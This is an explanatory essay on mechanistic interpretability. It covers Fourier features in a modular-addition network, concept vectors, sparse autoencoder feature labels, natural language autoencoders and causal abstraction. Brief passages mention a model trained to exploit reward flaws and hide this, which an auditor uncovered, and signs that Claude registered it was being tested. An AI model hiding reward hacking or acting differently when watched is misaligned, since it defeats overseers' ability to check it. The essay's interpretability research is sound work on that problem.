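# What counts as an explanation when a neural network's computation matches no human concept

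## What explaining a network means, and how human concepts can fail to fit

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure changes them slightly, example after example, until the outputs are close to the desired ones, so no person specifies the method the network ends up using. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out what that method is. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that studies the numbers inside the network as well as its inputs and outputs, and its practitioners often compare it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

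The comparison assumes that there is something readable to recover, which is often true, but researchers also find orderly computations that correspond to nothing a person would have thought to look for. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) to add two whole numbers modulo 113. This means giving the remainder when the sum is divided by 113, so 70 and 60 make 17. The network has a layer of 512 neurons, units that each output a single number. Plotted over all pairs of inputs, the output of neuron 0 is a wave that repeats 42 times as an input runs from 0 to 112.

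A pure cosine of neuron 0's frequency is highest at 0, next highest at 35 and 78, then at 43 and 70, then at 8 and 105. Multiplying any of these numbers by 42 gives a result very close to a multiple of 113. The numbers are not all even, large or prime. The question of what neuron 0 means therefore has an exact answer, but hardly the kind that someone asking it would hope for.

Neuron 0 is typical. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency accounts for more than 85 percent of the variation in output. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports one frequency per neuron across all 512 neurons of the network it examines. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) finds that the sum of a wave in one input and a wave in the other describes first-layer neurons well in several architectures.

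### What researchers look at inside a network

A neuron's activation is the number it outputs on a given input. The activations of a whole layer form a list of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Early work tried to interpret networks one neuron at a time, but a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things, so researchers turned to features. A feature is a quantity that the network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of activations, so that many neurons can jointly represent it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, ties the word to human-interpretable concepts. The wider sense is safer, because the survey's usage would exclude by definition any feature that matches no human concept, and those are the cases in dispute.

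A circuit is the part of a network, including its connections, that carries out a particular computation. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe a language model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". Some of its components search for an earlier "A", and others retrieve whatever came after it.

To find out whether a network represents some property, researchers often train a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts the property from the network's activations. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe a probe that labels each word of "The cat meows for dinner" with its part of speech. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it, and a sufficiently flexible probe can learn the labels more or less by itself. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that without proper controls,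 many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones.

A probe cannot establish what causes what in a network, so researchers need interventions, which are deliberate changes to activations or weights that test causal claims. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of five key frequencies from the scores the network assigns to possible answers, its error rose sharply. When they removed everything except those five, the error fell by 70 percent.

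### Why having all the weights is not enough

A researcher can read every weight in a network, run it on any input and record every intermediate number, which nobody studying a brain has ever been able to do. Even this access leaves something to explain. Researchers usually describe what is missing using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing an information-processing system. The top level is the goal, meaning which outputs should go with which inputs, and why. The middle level is the algorithm, meaning how the system represents its inputs and what steps turn them into outputs. The bottom level is the implementation, meaning the physical or software medium in which the steps happen. For the network above, the goal is addition modulo 113 and the implementation is a series of matrix multiplications on a chip. Researchers knew both before they looked inside the network,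 but they still had to find the algorithm.

The main work of explaining a network is at Marr's middle level, which covers representations and algorithms. Davies and Khakzar point out that simply calling the activations the representations and the run from input to output the algorithm is a trivial application of Marr's scheme. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note that every network has what they call a straightforward explanation, a full trace of the arithmetic on a given input. The trace is complete and correct, and is even a formal proof that this input yields this output, but a person who wanted to know how the network adds would learn almost nothing from it.

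On one influential account, the trace lacks compactness. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, compare tic-tac-toe with Go. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go, and any short list leaves out most of what a strong player needs. They expect networks for broad tasks to resemble Go, because such networks absorb countless separate facts about the world (their example is what adults know about balloons) that no formula will shorten. This is a good argument against a compact account of a whole large network, but a much weaker one against a compact account of a single computation inside it. The modular addition network, for example, can plainly be described compactly, as tic-tac-toe can.

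A compact description explains a network only if somebody can work from it, though. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file is shorter than the original file but no easier to understand.

Language models that read weights directly have not closed the gap. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), the frontier model Astra received about seventeen thousand numbers, the weights of a small network that encodes a simple game, with no tools and no way to run the network. Astra reliably reconstructed the layout of the game but missed mechanics such as which action whacks a mole. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, recovered the mole game's three-by-three grid in only three of ten attempts. Astra's result is impressive, but the layout is the easier half of the problem, and an auditor would most want to know the mechanics it missed.

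### Same answers, different steps

Suppose two people add 70 and 60 modulo 113. One adds in the ordinary way, gets 130, sees that this is too big and subtracts 113. The other has a dial with 113 marks, turns it forward 70 marks from 0 and then another 60, and reads off where it stops. Both get 17, and they agree on all 12,769 pairs of inputs. But only the first person ever writes down 130, because the dial has no mark for it.

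Someone could explain the dial by saying "it adds the numbers and subtracts 113 if necessary". Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call this explanation behaviourally faithful, because it gives the same outputs as the dial, but not explanatorily faithful. An explanation is explanatorily faithful only if its intermediate values match the network's intermediate activations, layer by layer, over a stated range of inputs. The trained network's method is much closer to the dial than to the pencil and paper. It turns each number into a rotation and combines the rotations, which Nanda and colleagues call the Fourier multiplication algorithm.

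No test of outputs could have revealed this, because the two procedures give the same output for every input. The distinction matters in practice for larger networks, where nobody can try all the inputs. Two models can score identically on a test set while one relies on a sound method and the other on a shortcut, and Barez and colleagues stress that the difference may become apparent only when something goes wrong in use.

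Under this definition, faithfulness comes in degrees, because the intermediate values need only match "closely". Whoever gives the explanation must also specify which pattern across 512 neurons counts as the dial standing at 17, and that choice is part of the explanation. The definition also assumes that there is one set of internal steps to be faithful to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is, while Barez and colleagues list the question among the field's open problems.

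### What a concept is, and who has it

Whether neuron 0 "matches a human concept" depends on what a concept is. The most useful definition here comes from research on chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for new chess ideas inside AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman by playing against itself. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning that it helps to solve a task and leaves out irrelevant detail. For example, someone who has learned what a beak is can use it to pick out birds. The test of a concept is therefore whether teaching it to another person or model makes them better at the task.

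Other definitions are less strict. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) counts as a machine concept any property that some function of the machine determines, from "the machine refuses to answer" to "neuron 1383 fires", and proposes to measure a person's grasp of it by how well they predict it on new examples. By that definition, neuron 0 is a concept just because it exists. Rotation by a given number of marks also passes the stricter transfer test, because a pupil who has learned the dial can add with it. The wave in neuron 0 does not pass on its own, because a pure cosine has the same value at 35 and at 78, and a pupil who can't tell those numbers apart can't add with it. A single neuron may be too small a piece of the network to interpret by itself.

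Schut and colleagues write M for what a machine knows and H for what humans know. Some knowledge is in both sets, some is only in H, and some is only in M. Concepts in that last group, M minus H, are machine-only concepts. Schut and colleagues criticize interpretability research for mostly trying to fit all of M into the overlap. They illustrate M minus H with move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and which surprised both him and the commentators.

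People may still be able to learn a concept that only the machine has. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "alien concepts" for the smaller set within M minus H that matter to the model's computation and that no translation or explanation would make a person understand. Whether any important ones exist is an open conjecture. The everyday use of "alien" is looser. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, observe that people apply it to systems with unusual abilities, unwelcome goals, or ideas that humans were unlikely to think of. None of these uses implies that there is anything a human could not understand.

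The phrase "matches no human concept" can thus cover quite different situations, and it helps to keep four cases apart:

1. An everyday concept fits. Image classifiers contain features for wheels, windows and car bodies, and use them to recognise cars.
2. Known mathematics fits, but no everyday concept does. The modular addition network belongs here.
3. Nothing people now know fits, but they could learn it. Schut and colleagues showed positions that exemplify AlphaZero's concepts to four top grandmasters, who afterwards found its moves more often.
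4. Nothing fits, and people could not learn it. This is the case of the alien concept.

The chess example is less clear-cut than its place in the list suggests. In one position, most players would continue on the kingside by capturing with the rook, whereas AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the queenside. That description uses only ordinary chess vocabulary. The judgement of when the plan is right seems to be new, and Schut and colleagues say that the concepts often combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar circumstances.

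There is no agreed example of an alien concept, and it is not obvious what one would look like. Pierucci and colleagues usefully point out that researchers might locate a representation, measure when it is active and change the model's behaviour by altering it, all without being able to say what it represents. They also argue formally that the possible distinctions over an idealised space of internal states outnumber all finite descriptions. This argument shows little about trained networks by itself, because a trained network is finite and its weights are a finite description of whatever distinctions it computes. Any remaining problem is that this description may be far too long to understand, which is again a question of compactness. Pierucci and colleagues accept that whether trained models contain representations humans cannot understand is an empirical question. Years of failed attempts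 to interpret a representation would not settle the question, because they would be only weak evidence that nobody could interpret it.

The line between the first two cases depends on the audience. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies, is an everyday concept to an electrical engineer, who might well say that neuron 0 matches a human concept perfectly. A chess player with no mathematics would say that it matches nothing, and neither would be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the best explanation always depends on the concepts its recipient starts with and on what the recipient wants to do with it. H therefore differs between professions and grows over time. What the four grandmasters learned became part of H when they learned it. A claim that some computation matches no human concept is incomplete without specifying whose concepts are meant and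 how much teaching those people have had.

People who agree on all of this still disagree about what would count as an explanation of neuron 0. Some hold that an explanation must end in concepts its audience already has, because otherwise the audience cannot check it or act on it. Others are satisfied once someone has identified the algorithm and confirmed it by intervention, even if its steps have no familiar names. Others would rather have people learn the machine's concepts, as the grandmasters did. And some doubt that any person needs to understand the explanation, as long as it can be used to predict or control the network.

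## The view that explanations must be in human concepts

Suppose a hospital uses a network to decide which patients get a scan, and a patient it turns down asks whether her race affected the decision. The hospital could give her a complete and correct algorithm for the network, including every intermediate quantity. That would not answer her question if nobody could say which of those quantities, if any, stands for race.

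People who think an explanation must end in human concepts start from questions such as whether the model is lying or what it wants. Laws and professional codes also use human concepts, such as "race", "consent" and "deceive", rather than referring to particular neurons. On this view, someone may use the algorithm as evidence in building an explanation, but the explanation itself must answer the question in the terms in which it was asked.

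The most developed version of the view is in the philosopher David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He thinks that even a full list of the concepts active in a model would not be enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". In his view, an explanation must therefore identify which propositions (complete statements that can be true or false) the model represents, and whether it represents each as a belief, a goal, a probability or something else. He calls this project propositional interpretability. The second part matters because a model that believes lenders often refuse loans to some group is describing the world, but a model that has those refusals as a goal is dangerous. A list of active concepts also couldn't establish that a model had lied, because to lie is to assert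 what one believes to be false in order to mislead.

Chalmers's concrete goal is a "thought log", which one system would write by reading another's internals. His sample log for a chess program contains the goal of winning, a judgement (with probability 0.8) that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A better log would also give reasons by linking each entry to the earlier ones that produced it. Nobody has built such a system, and he expects the work to take decades.

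Belief and desire may be the wrong categories for a machine, and Chalmers accepts that they may need refining. He proposes looser versions that require no mind, so that a thermostat can represent a temperature of 60 degrees and aim at 70. A harder objection is that the algorithm alone could predict everything the system does. He grants that algorithmic explanations often predict better, but replies that people may be unable to follow them, and that such explanations give no reasons for an action and miss generalisations. He accepts more than one kind of explanation, and even allows for propositions that no human language can express and that would need new notation. This is a large concession, because the patient would have to learn the notation before she could understand the log.

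He also offers a useful way to think about testing labels. Philosophers have two main criteria for what an internal state represents. The first is information, meaning that a state represents cats if cats typically cause it. The second is use, meaning that a state represents cats if boosting it makes the system talk about cats or act as if cats were there. A good label should meet both criteria.

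### Concept vectors

The most direct method starts from a concept the researcher already has. To look for "striped", a researcher collects pictures with stripes and random pictures without them, runs them through the network and records the activations at one layer. A simple probe then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups of activations. The concept vector is perpendicular to that boundary and points towards the striped side.

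The researcher can test whether the network has information about the concept by checking whether the vector sorts new pictures correctly. To test whether the network uses that information, the researcher measures how well the vector lines up with the direction that raises the network's score for some class, such as "zebra", and compares the result with those for vectors from random sets of pictures. The hospital could do the same with patient records and the decision to scan.

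Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, objects that examples never fully determine a meaning. Where people see a plane, a network may be picking out a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and the same pictures fit both descriptions. Lisa Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, uses artificial images of coloured and patterned shapes to demonstrate the problem. Examples with stripes only on the left of the image produce a different "striped" vector from examples with stripes only on the right, and the two vectors give different scores for the same class. When red and triangles occur together more often in the data, their vectors become more alike, and "red" starts to score higher for the class of striped triangles. Vectors for the same concept can also be inconsistent across layers.

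The hospital could easily make this mistake. If most of the Black patients in its example set came from one clinic, the "race" vector would partly encode which clinic a patient came from, and the hospital couldn't tell this from the probe's accuracy.

Räz replies that researchers can partly overcome the problem by combining methods and using synthetic data. Schut, for example, controls which properties occur together in her images, so she can tell what a vector is tracking. The reply is convincing for stripes but less so for race, which in real records correlates with postcode, income and many other things that nobody can vary independently. The method is also limited to properties that researchers thought to look for.

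### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

A sparse autoencoder produces candidate concepts without being given any. It is a small network that turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original vector from the list. Each position in the list is a feature. Chalmers describes a sparse autoencoder that researchers trained on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It has 34 million features, and about 100 are active at a time. One feature is active on text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" does well on both information and use, although other bridges can also activate the feature.

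Features come without names, and there are too many for people to label by hand. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes the standard procedure. Researchers collect texts on which a feature fires and ask a language model to describe what the texts have in common. A second model then uses the description to predict where the feature fires in new texts. In a complementary test, a model writes new texts from the description, and researchers check whether the feature fires on them.

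A real case shows how the scoring works. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) gives activations for a unit in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and labels it as responding specifically to "How". (ITDA is an alternative to sparse autoencoders, but labels for its units work the same way.) The last row of the table adds six silent texts for illustration, assuming that one contains "how" in lowercase and the judge misclassifies it. The last column shows a rival label, "technical questions that open with 'Q:How to'".

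| Text | Activation | Judge given "How" | Judge given the rival label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q:How to handle puppeteer exception… | 4.331 | fires | fires |
| Q:How to change the trigonometric identity… | 4.331 | fires | fires |
| Q:How to write a React Stateless… | 4.331 | fires | fires |
| How do we promote your campaign? | 3.211 | fires | silent |
| How can I have PHP remove… | 2.879 | fires | silent |
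| How make autoscroll in Scintilla? | 1.996 | fires | silent |
| Six silent texts (assumed) | 0 | 5 of 6 right | 6 of 6 right |
| Score | | 11 of 12 (92%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |

The rival label is true of all three of the strongest texts, so an explainer given only those three could easily have written it, and a judge given only those three would have given both labels a perfect score. Researchers have answered the objection that a label can fit the strongest activations and miss the rest by using a wider sample of texts. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the explainer is given up to ten of the strongest texts and five from each quarter of the range of activations. The judge is given up to 50 texts on which the feature fires and 50 on which it doesn't, plus up to 50 harder texts on which it doesn't fire but a similar feature does.

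A label's score can depend heavily on the balance between firing and silent texts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) considers a rare feature that fires on "Socrates" and "Los Angeles", with a label that mentions only Socrates. If the test texts contain neither, the judge answers "silent" every time and the wrong label gets a perfect score.

Even with careful sampling, testing one feature at a time will miss some errors. *DECODE* (2026) describes feature absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions that another feature covers. For example, a feature might fire on every European capital except Lisbon, which has its own feature. The label "European capitals" would predict nearly all of the first feature's behaviour. Texts written to fit the label would reveal the exception only if some mentioned Lisbon.

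*SAEExplainer* (2026) presents two examples of wrong feature labels. The public catalogue Neuronpedia describes one feature as web development instructions, but it responds to the Dart programming language. An existing labelling method described another as third-person singular verbs, but the trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. Texts written from the wrong labels failed to activate either feature. These cases were hand-picked, so they illustrate a kind of error but don't show how common it is.

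*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) gives a broader measurement, covering 722 features that people had labelled in two small language models. Of these, 82.1 percent share their label with at least one other feature, and 101 features across 18 layers are labelled "plural nouns". The usual scoring method misses this because the judge never has to tell one feature from another. "Plural nouns" may be correct for all 101 features, but a reader can't learn from it what distinguishes one of them from the rest. The paper proposes scoring labels on whether they distinguish a feature from its neighbours.

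A deeper worry is that an autoencoder trained twice on the same network, from different random starting numbers, can find different features. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the method's known failures. If features were the network's own concepts, they should not depend on the starting point of a separate tool. The best reply is that each label is a claim about one direction in the network's activations, which researchers can test by prediction and intervention whichever run found the direction. This defends individual labels but does not support the hope of a complete catalogue of features, since another run might produce a different one.

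The scoring procedure does not require familiar concepts. For neuron 0 in the modular addition network, "a cosine with 42 cycles" would predict the output very well, while an everyday label would probably do little better than guessing. If every everyday label scores low, the reason may be that no everyday concept fits or that the explainer is poor.

### Descriptions in ordinary language

Sparse autoencoders and similar tools have been informative, but as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out, someone still has to interpret their output. Newer methods train a language model to describe another model's activations in sentences.

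The earliest of these is LatentQA, which means answering questions about activations. Training requires examples with known answers. In one example, a user tells the assistant to work a logical paradox about quantum mechanics into its next response. Researchers record activations from the conversation and pair them with a question, such as how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer, which mentions the paradox. They then train a model to produce that answer from the activations.

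Early LatentQA models did this only for narrow subjects. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a model on a much wider range of tasks so that it can take arbitrary questions, and tests it on tasks unlike those in training. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) repeats the method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On tasks held out from training, its oracle was right 92.5 percent of the time about the language of a text, 85.3 percent about the topic of a news story and 84.1 percent about singular or plural, where guessing would give 50 percent.

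But those are easy questions about the input, and a question can also suggest its own answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording a question changed the scores of the paper's own oracles by up to ten points. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented a rationale about memorable brand names.

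Their alternative, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), needs no questions. It consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close. The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

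A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The NLAs in the study score 0.6 to 0.8. This objective doesn't require readable text, and some early runs produced gibberish, so both models first train on summaries that Claude wrote of the source texts.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka", the only cue in the prompt that might have suggested it. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to look for, and find, faulty training examples in which someone had translated only the prompt into English. They also tested whether Claude used the information in these descriptions. While Claude was writing a couplet, the description mentioned a plan to rhyme on "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both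 versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own. This changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time.

One objection is that a fluent description may be invented, and test results support it. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One judge model saw only the description and answered questions about the source text. Another saw both and checked each claim in the description. The first judge was right 79 to 86 percent of the time on twelve classification tasks, but the second found 76 to 93 percent of the claims unsupported or contradicted. In one example, from an NLA that the researchers trained themselves, the source text gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description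 gives the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

Both figures can be true because a wrong detail may still convey the right theme. A description that names a Korean king who is nowhere in the text still conveys that the text is about Korean history. According to figures in Zhang and Turner (2026), *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, claims from the NLA for Opus 4.6 hold up 64 percent of the time for themes, 28 percent for named entities and 24 percent for details. A description can also contain a correct word by luck. *Verbalizing Activation Differences* reports that "book" appeared in 40 percent of one model's descriptions where the target was some other word.

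Zhang and Turner's experiment shows that an NLA's descriptions can be false and still allow good reconstruction. They trained one NLA in the normal way and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. The NLA trained on false summaries reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal one, even though 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible. One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that part of a description matters most for reconstruction. Zhang and Turner used a single small model and relatively little data, and even their normal NLA was much less accurate than Anthropic's.

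There are several replies to this objection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for themes and trusting claims that recur at several positions in the text, since these are true more often. Lek and colleagues changed the reward to credit descriptions for narrowing down the range of possible activations, even when they don't improve the single best guess. In the three models they tried, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 78–84 percent to 61–73 percent, a real improvement, though most claims still lacked support. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) recover the source text from the activation and then question a separate model that reads only the recovered text. A person can inspect that text, but it records what the original model read and may leave out how that model interpreted it.

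These checks also cover only claims about the input. Claims about what a model believes or intends, which auditors most want, have no source text to compare with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked one such claim indirectly, by making test prompts more realistic so that Claude should be less likely to think it was being tested. The descriptions then tended to mention testing less often, as they should if they track something real. This supports reading the descriptions as a rough gauge, but not relying on any single sentence in them.

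### Do the descriptions help anyone predict a model?

A useful explanation in human concepts should help someone predict what a model will do when circumstances change. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on behaviour that arose in ordinary use. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a short function named randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma misstated the range in 1 of 30.

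They collected many such edits, some of which changed the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and some by no more than 15. A capable language model then read the original conversation and predicted whether each edit would make a difference. In some runs it could also consult labelled sparse autoencoder features, an activation oracle or an NLA. None of the three made its predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone. This held for both models studied and for predictors from three companies.

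The tools changed the predictor's answers, but made them worse about as often as better. Their output nearly always mentioned both the relevant concept and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that made a difference, the NLA's descriptions stated a causal link between the two in only 0.6 percent of cases. This is roughly what one would expect from Chalmers's argument, since a list of what is active omits the reasons that his fuller log would include.

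Defenders can point to better results elsewhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an automated auditor investigate a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and to hide this. With an NLA, the auditor could find the root cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. A secret trained into a model is probably easier to find than an ordinary mistake, because it affects so much of what the model represents.

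A description that listed "race" as active on the patient's record would not settle whether race affected the network's output. The hospital would learn more by changing the race on the record and running the network again. That experiment uses only human concepts and needs no access to activations. But the network might also infer her race from her postcode, and to find that out, somebody would have to look inside the network for a quantity that could properly be called race.

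## The view that identifying the algorithm is enough

Suppose researchers find that one layer of a network takes eight evenly spaced readings of a sound and computes their Fourier transform. For each of several frequencies, the layer multiplies the readings by the heights of a sine wave and adds up the products, then does the same with a cosine wave. Each total is large when the sound contains that wave, and the two totals together give the strength of the frequency. The layer has no feature for speech, music or anything else the sound might be. People who think identifying the algorithm is enough would still say the researchers have explained the layer.

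The best argument for this view is that a known algorithm already has a theory. Mathematicians worked out long ago why the Fourier transform is correct. For the frequencies the layer covers, the products of two different waves add up to zero, so a strong wave at one frequency does not affect the total for another. The theory also describes where the method does badly. A click, with one reading of 1 and seven of 0, comes out equally strong at every frequency, and the strengths are the same whether the click came first or last. If somebody deletes the part of the layer that handles the three-cycle wave, the network should lose only that wave.

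The researchers could make all of these predictions as soon as they recognised the algorithm, without using any everyday concepts. A label is much less useful for prediction. "European capitals" summarises when a feature has fired so far, but it would not lead anyone to expect an exception for Lisbon.

### Four criteria for a mechanistic explanation

The claim "this layer computes a Fourier transform" could be precise or a loose analogy, so people who hold this view need a standard for telling which it is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that an explanation counts as mechanistic only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

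A model-level explanation is about the network itself and leaves out the prompts, tools and sampling rules that surround it in a product. The Fourier claim qualifies because it concerns one layer's weights and activations, but "The chatbot gets its sums right because it calls a calculator" doesn't, because it relies on a tool outside the network. This restriction has a drawback, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept. People deal with whole systems, and an account of one model may reveal little about a system in which many models work together.

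An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist, not to convenient fictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of explaining a pen's fall from a desk by saying that the aether pushed a bottle into it. This explanation gives a chain of causes, but it isn't ontic because there is no aether. The Fourier claim is ontic if researchers can find, for each frequency, a pattern of activations that encodes its strength, but not if they only mean that the layer behaves as though it computed a Fourier transform.

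An argument that Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow from the philosophy of science gives a reason to think such a pattern is real and not just a useful way of talking. It would be a miracle for a theory to keep making accurate new predictions if it were nowhere near true. So an explanation that correctly predicts the activations at every layer and the effects of interventions is probably close to the truth. This is persuasive for the Fourier claim, which predicts exact numbers that could easily turn out wrong, but much less so for a vague story that many different mechanisms would fit.

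A causal-mechanistic explanation must follow the process from input to output with no gaps. The Fourier claim falls short because it covers only one step. Researchers would still have to explain how the readings reach the layer and what later layers do with the frequencies. Correlations ("the layer is more active for music") and purposes ("the layer is there to detect rhythm") don't meet the criterion either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanations by purpose telic, as in "the heart exists to pump blood". They also class Chalmers's propositional interpretability as not causal-mechanistic, though they expect it to be useful.

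Finally, an explanation is falsifiable if some possible observation would disprove it. The Fourier claim would be false if a click came out stronger at one frequency than at another, or if deleting the three-cycle part changed the network's answer for a sound that contained no three-cycle wave. Almost no observation could disprove the claim that "this layer processes frequency information."

The four criteria suit this view because none of them requires a familiar concept. But they are not enough, because the full trace of a network's arithmetic arguably meets all four and still leaves a reader with almost no understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the criteria only as conditions for a valid explanation, and in a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they ask what makes one valid explanation better than another.

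### Causal abstraction

The view also needs an exact account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the most developed one, which treats the network and the algorithm as two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of others. An intervention overrides a rule, for example by holding a variable at a value the researcher chooses.

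Call the network L and the algorithm H. Two maps connect them. The map τ turns a state of the network, meaning the values of all its neurons, into values for the algorithm's variables. The map ω turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm correctly describes the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

where "Run" means the state that a model ends up in. In words, a researcher can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or can translate the intervention first and run the algorithm, and the answer is the same either way. Geiger and colleagues call this relation an exact transformation. They reserve "constructive abstraction" for the case in which each of the algorithm's variables has its own separate group of neurons, and any neurons left over are ignored.

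One of their examples is small enough to check by hand. The network takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. It has two hidden neurons:

y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂
y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden neurons hold the two input bits in a coordinate system rotated by 20 degrees. The output neuron outputs 1 if 1.28y₁ + 0.60y₂ equals 2 (apart from rounding), and 0 otherwise.

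| Input bits | y₁ | y₂ | 1.28y₁ + 0.60y₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | −0.34 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1.28 | 0.60 | 2 | 1 |

A natural guess at the algorithm is "store the first bit as A and the second as B, then output 1 if A + B = 2". It gives the right output in all four rows. The obvious guess about where the network stores these values is that the first neuron holds A and the second holds B.

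An interchange intervention can test this. The researcher runs the network on one input but replaces some activations with the values they had on another input. For example, the researcher can run the network on the input 1, 0 and replace y₂ with 0.94, its value for the input 0, 1. If the second neuron holds B, then A and B are now both 1 and the output should be 1. But the weighted sum is 1.28 × 0.94 + 0.60 × 0.94, or about 1.77, and the output is 0, so the obvious answer is wrong.

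The right map undoes the tilt:

A = 0.94y₁ − 0.34y₂
B = 0.34y₁ + 0.94y₂

To change B from 0 to 1 without changing A, the researcher adds 0.34 to y₁ and 0.94 to y₂. For the input 1, 0 this gives hidden values of 1.28 and 0.60, and the output becomes 1, as the algorithm predicts. The researcher can leave each bit alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, which makes nine combinations for each of the four inputs, and the network and the algorithm give the same output in all 36 cases. The hidden layer therefore represents the second bit as a direction across both neurons, which anyone who looked at one neuron at a time would miss.

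In a larger network, nobody knows the tilt in advance. A method called distributed alignment search learns from data which directions to use. The network need not match the algorithm perfectly, so researchers then report how often the two agree under interchange interventions.

The map can also leave out detail, so an algorithm can be far shorter than the trace of the arithmetic and still be correct. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network whose first layer checks whether two bits are equal. One neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₂ − x₁, and both replace negative results with 0. If the bits are equal, both neurons give 0, and if not, one of them gives 1. The algorithm needs only one variable, which records whether the two neurons give the same value. The inputs 1, 0 and 0, 1 produce different states in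 the network but the same value of this variable. The algorithm is still a correct description, because the next layer gives both neurons identical weights, so its result doesn't depend on which neuron gave the 1.

The definition doesn't limit how complicated τ can be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a limit, any network can be matched to any algorithm under reasonable assumptions. The definition therefore needs a limit, and most researchers allow only linear maps, such as the one that undoes the tilt.

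### Filter banks and the scattering transform

Image recognition is a more realistic example than two bits. As a network learns to classify images, its earlier layers come to represent edges, lines and curves, which later layers combine into more complex shapes. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) describes how researchers at OpenAI set out to reverse-engineer the curve-detecting circuit of an image classifier called InceptionV1, then rebuild the circuit's algorithm from scratch in a new network.

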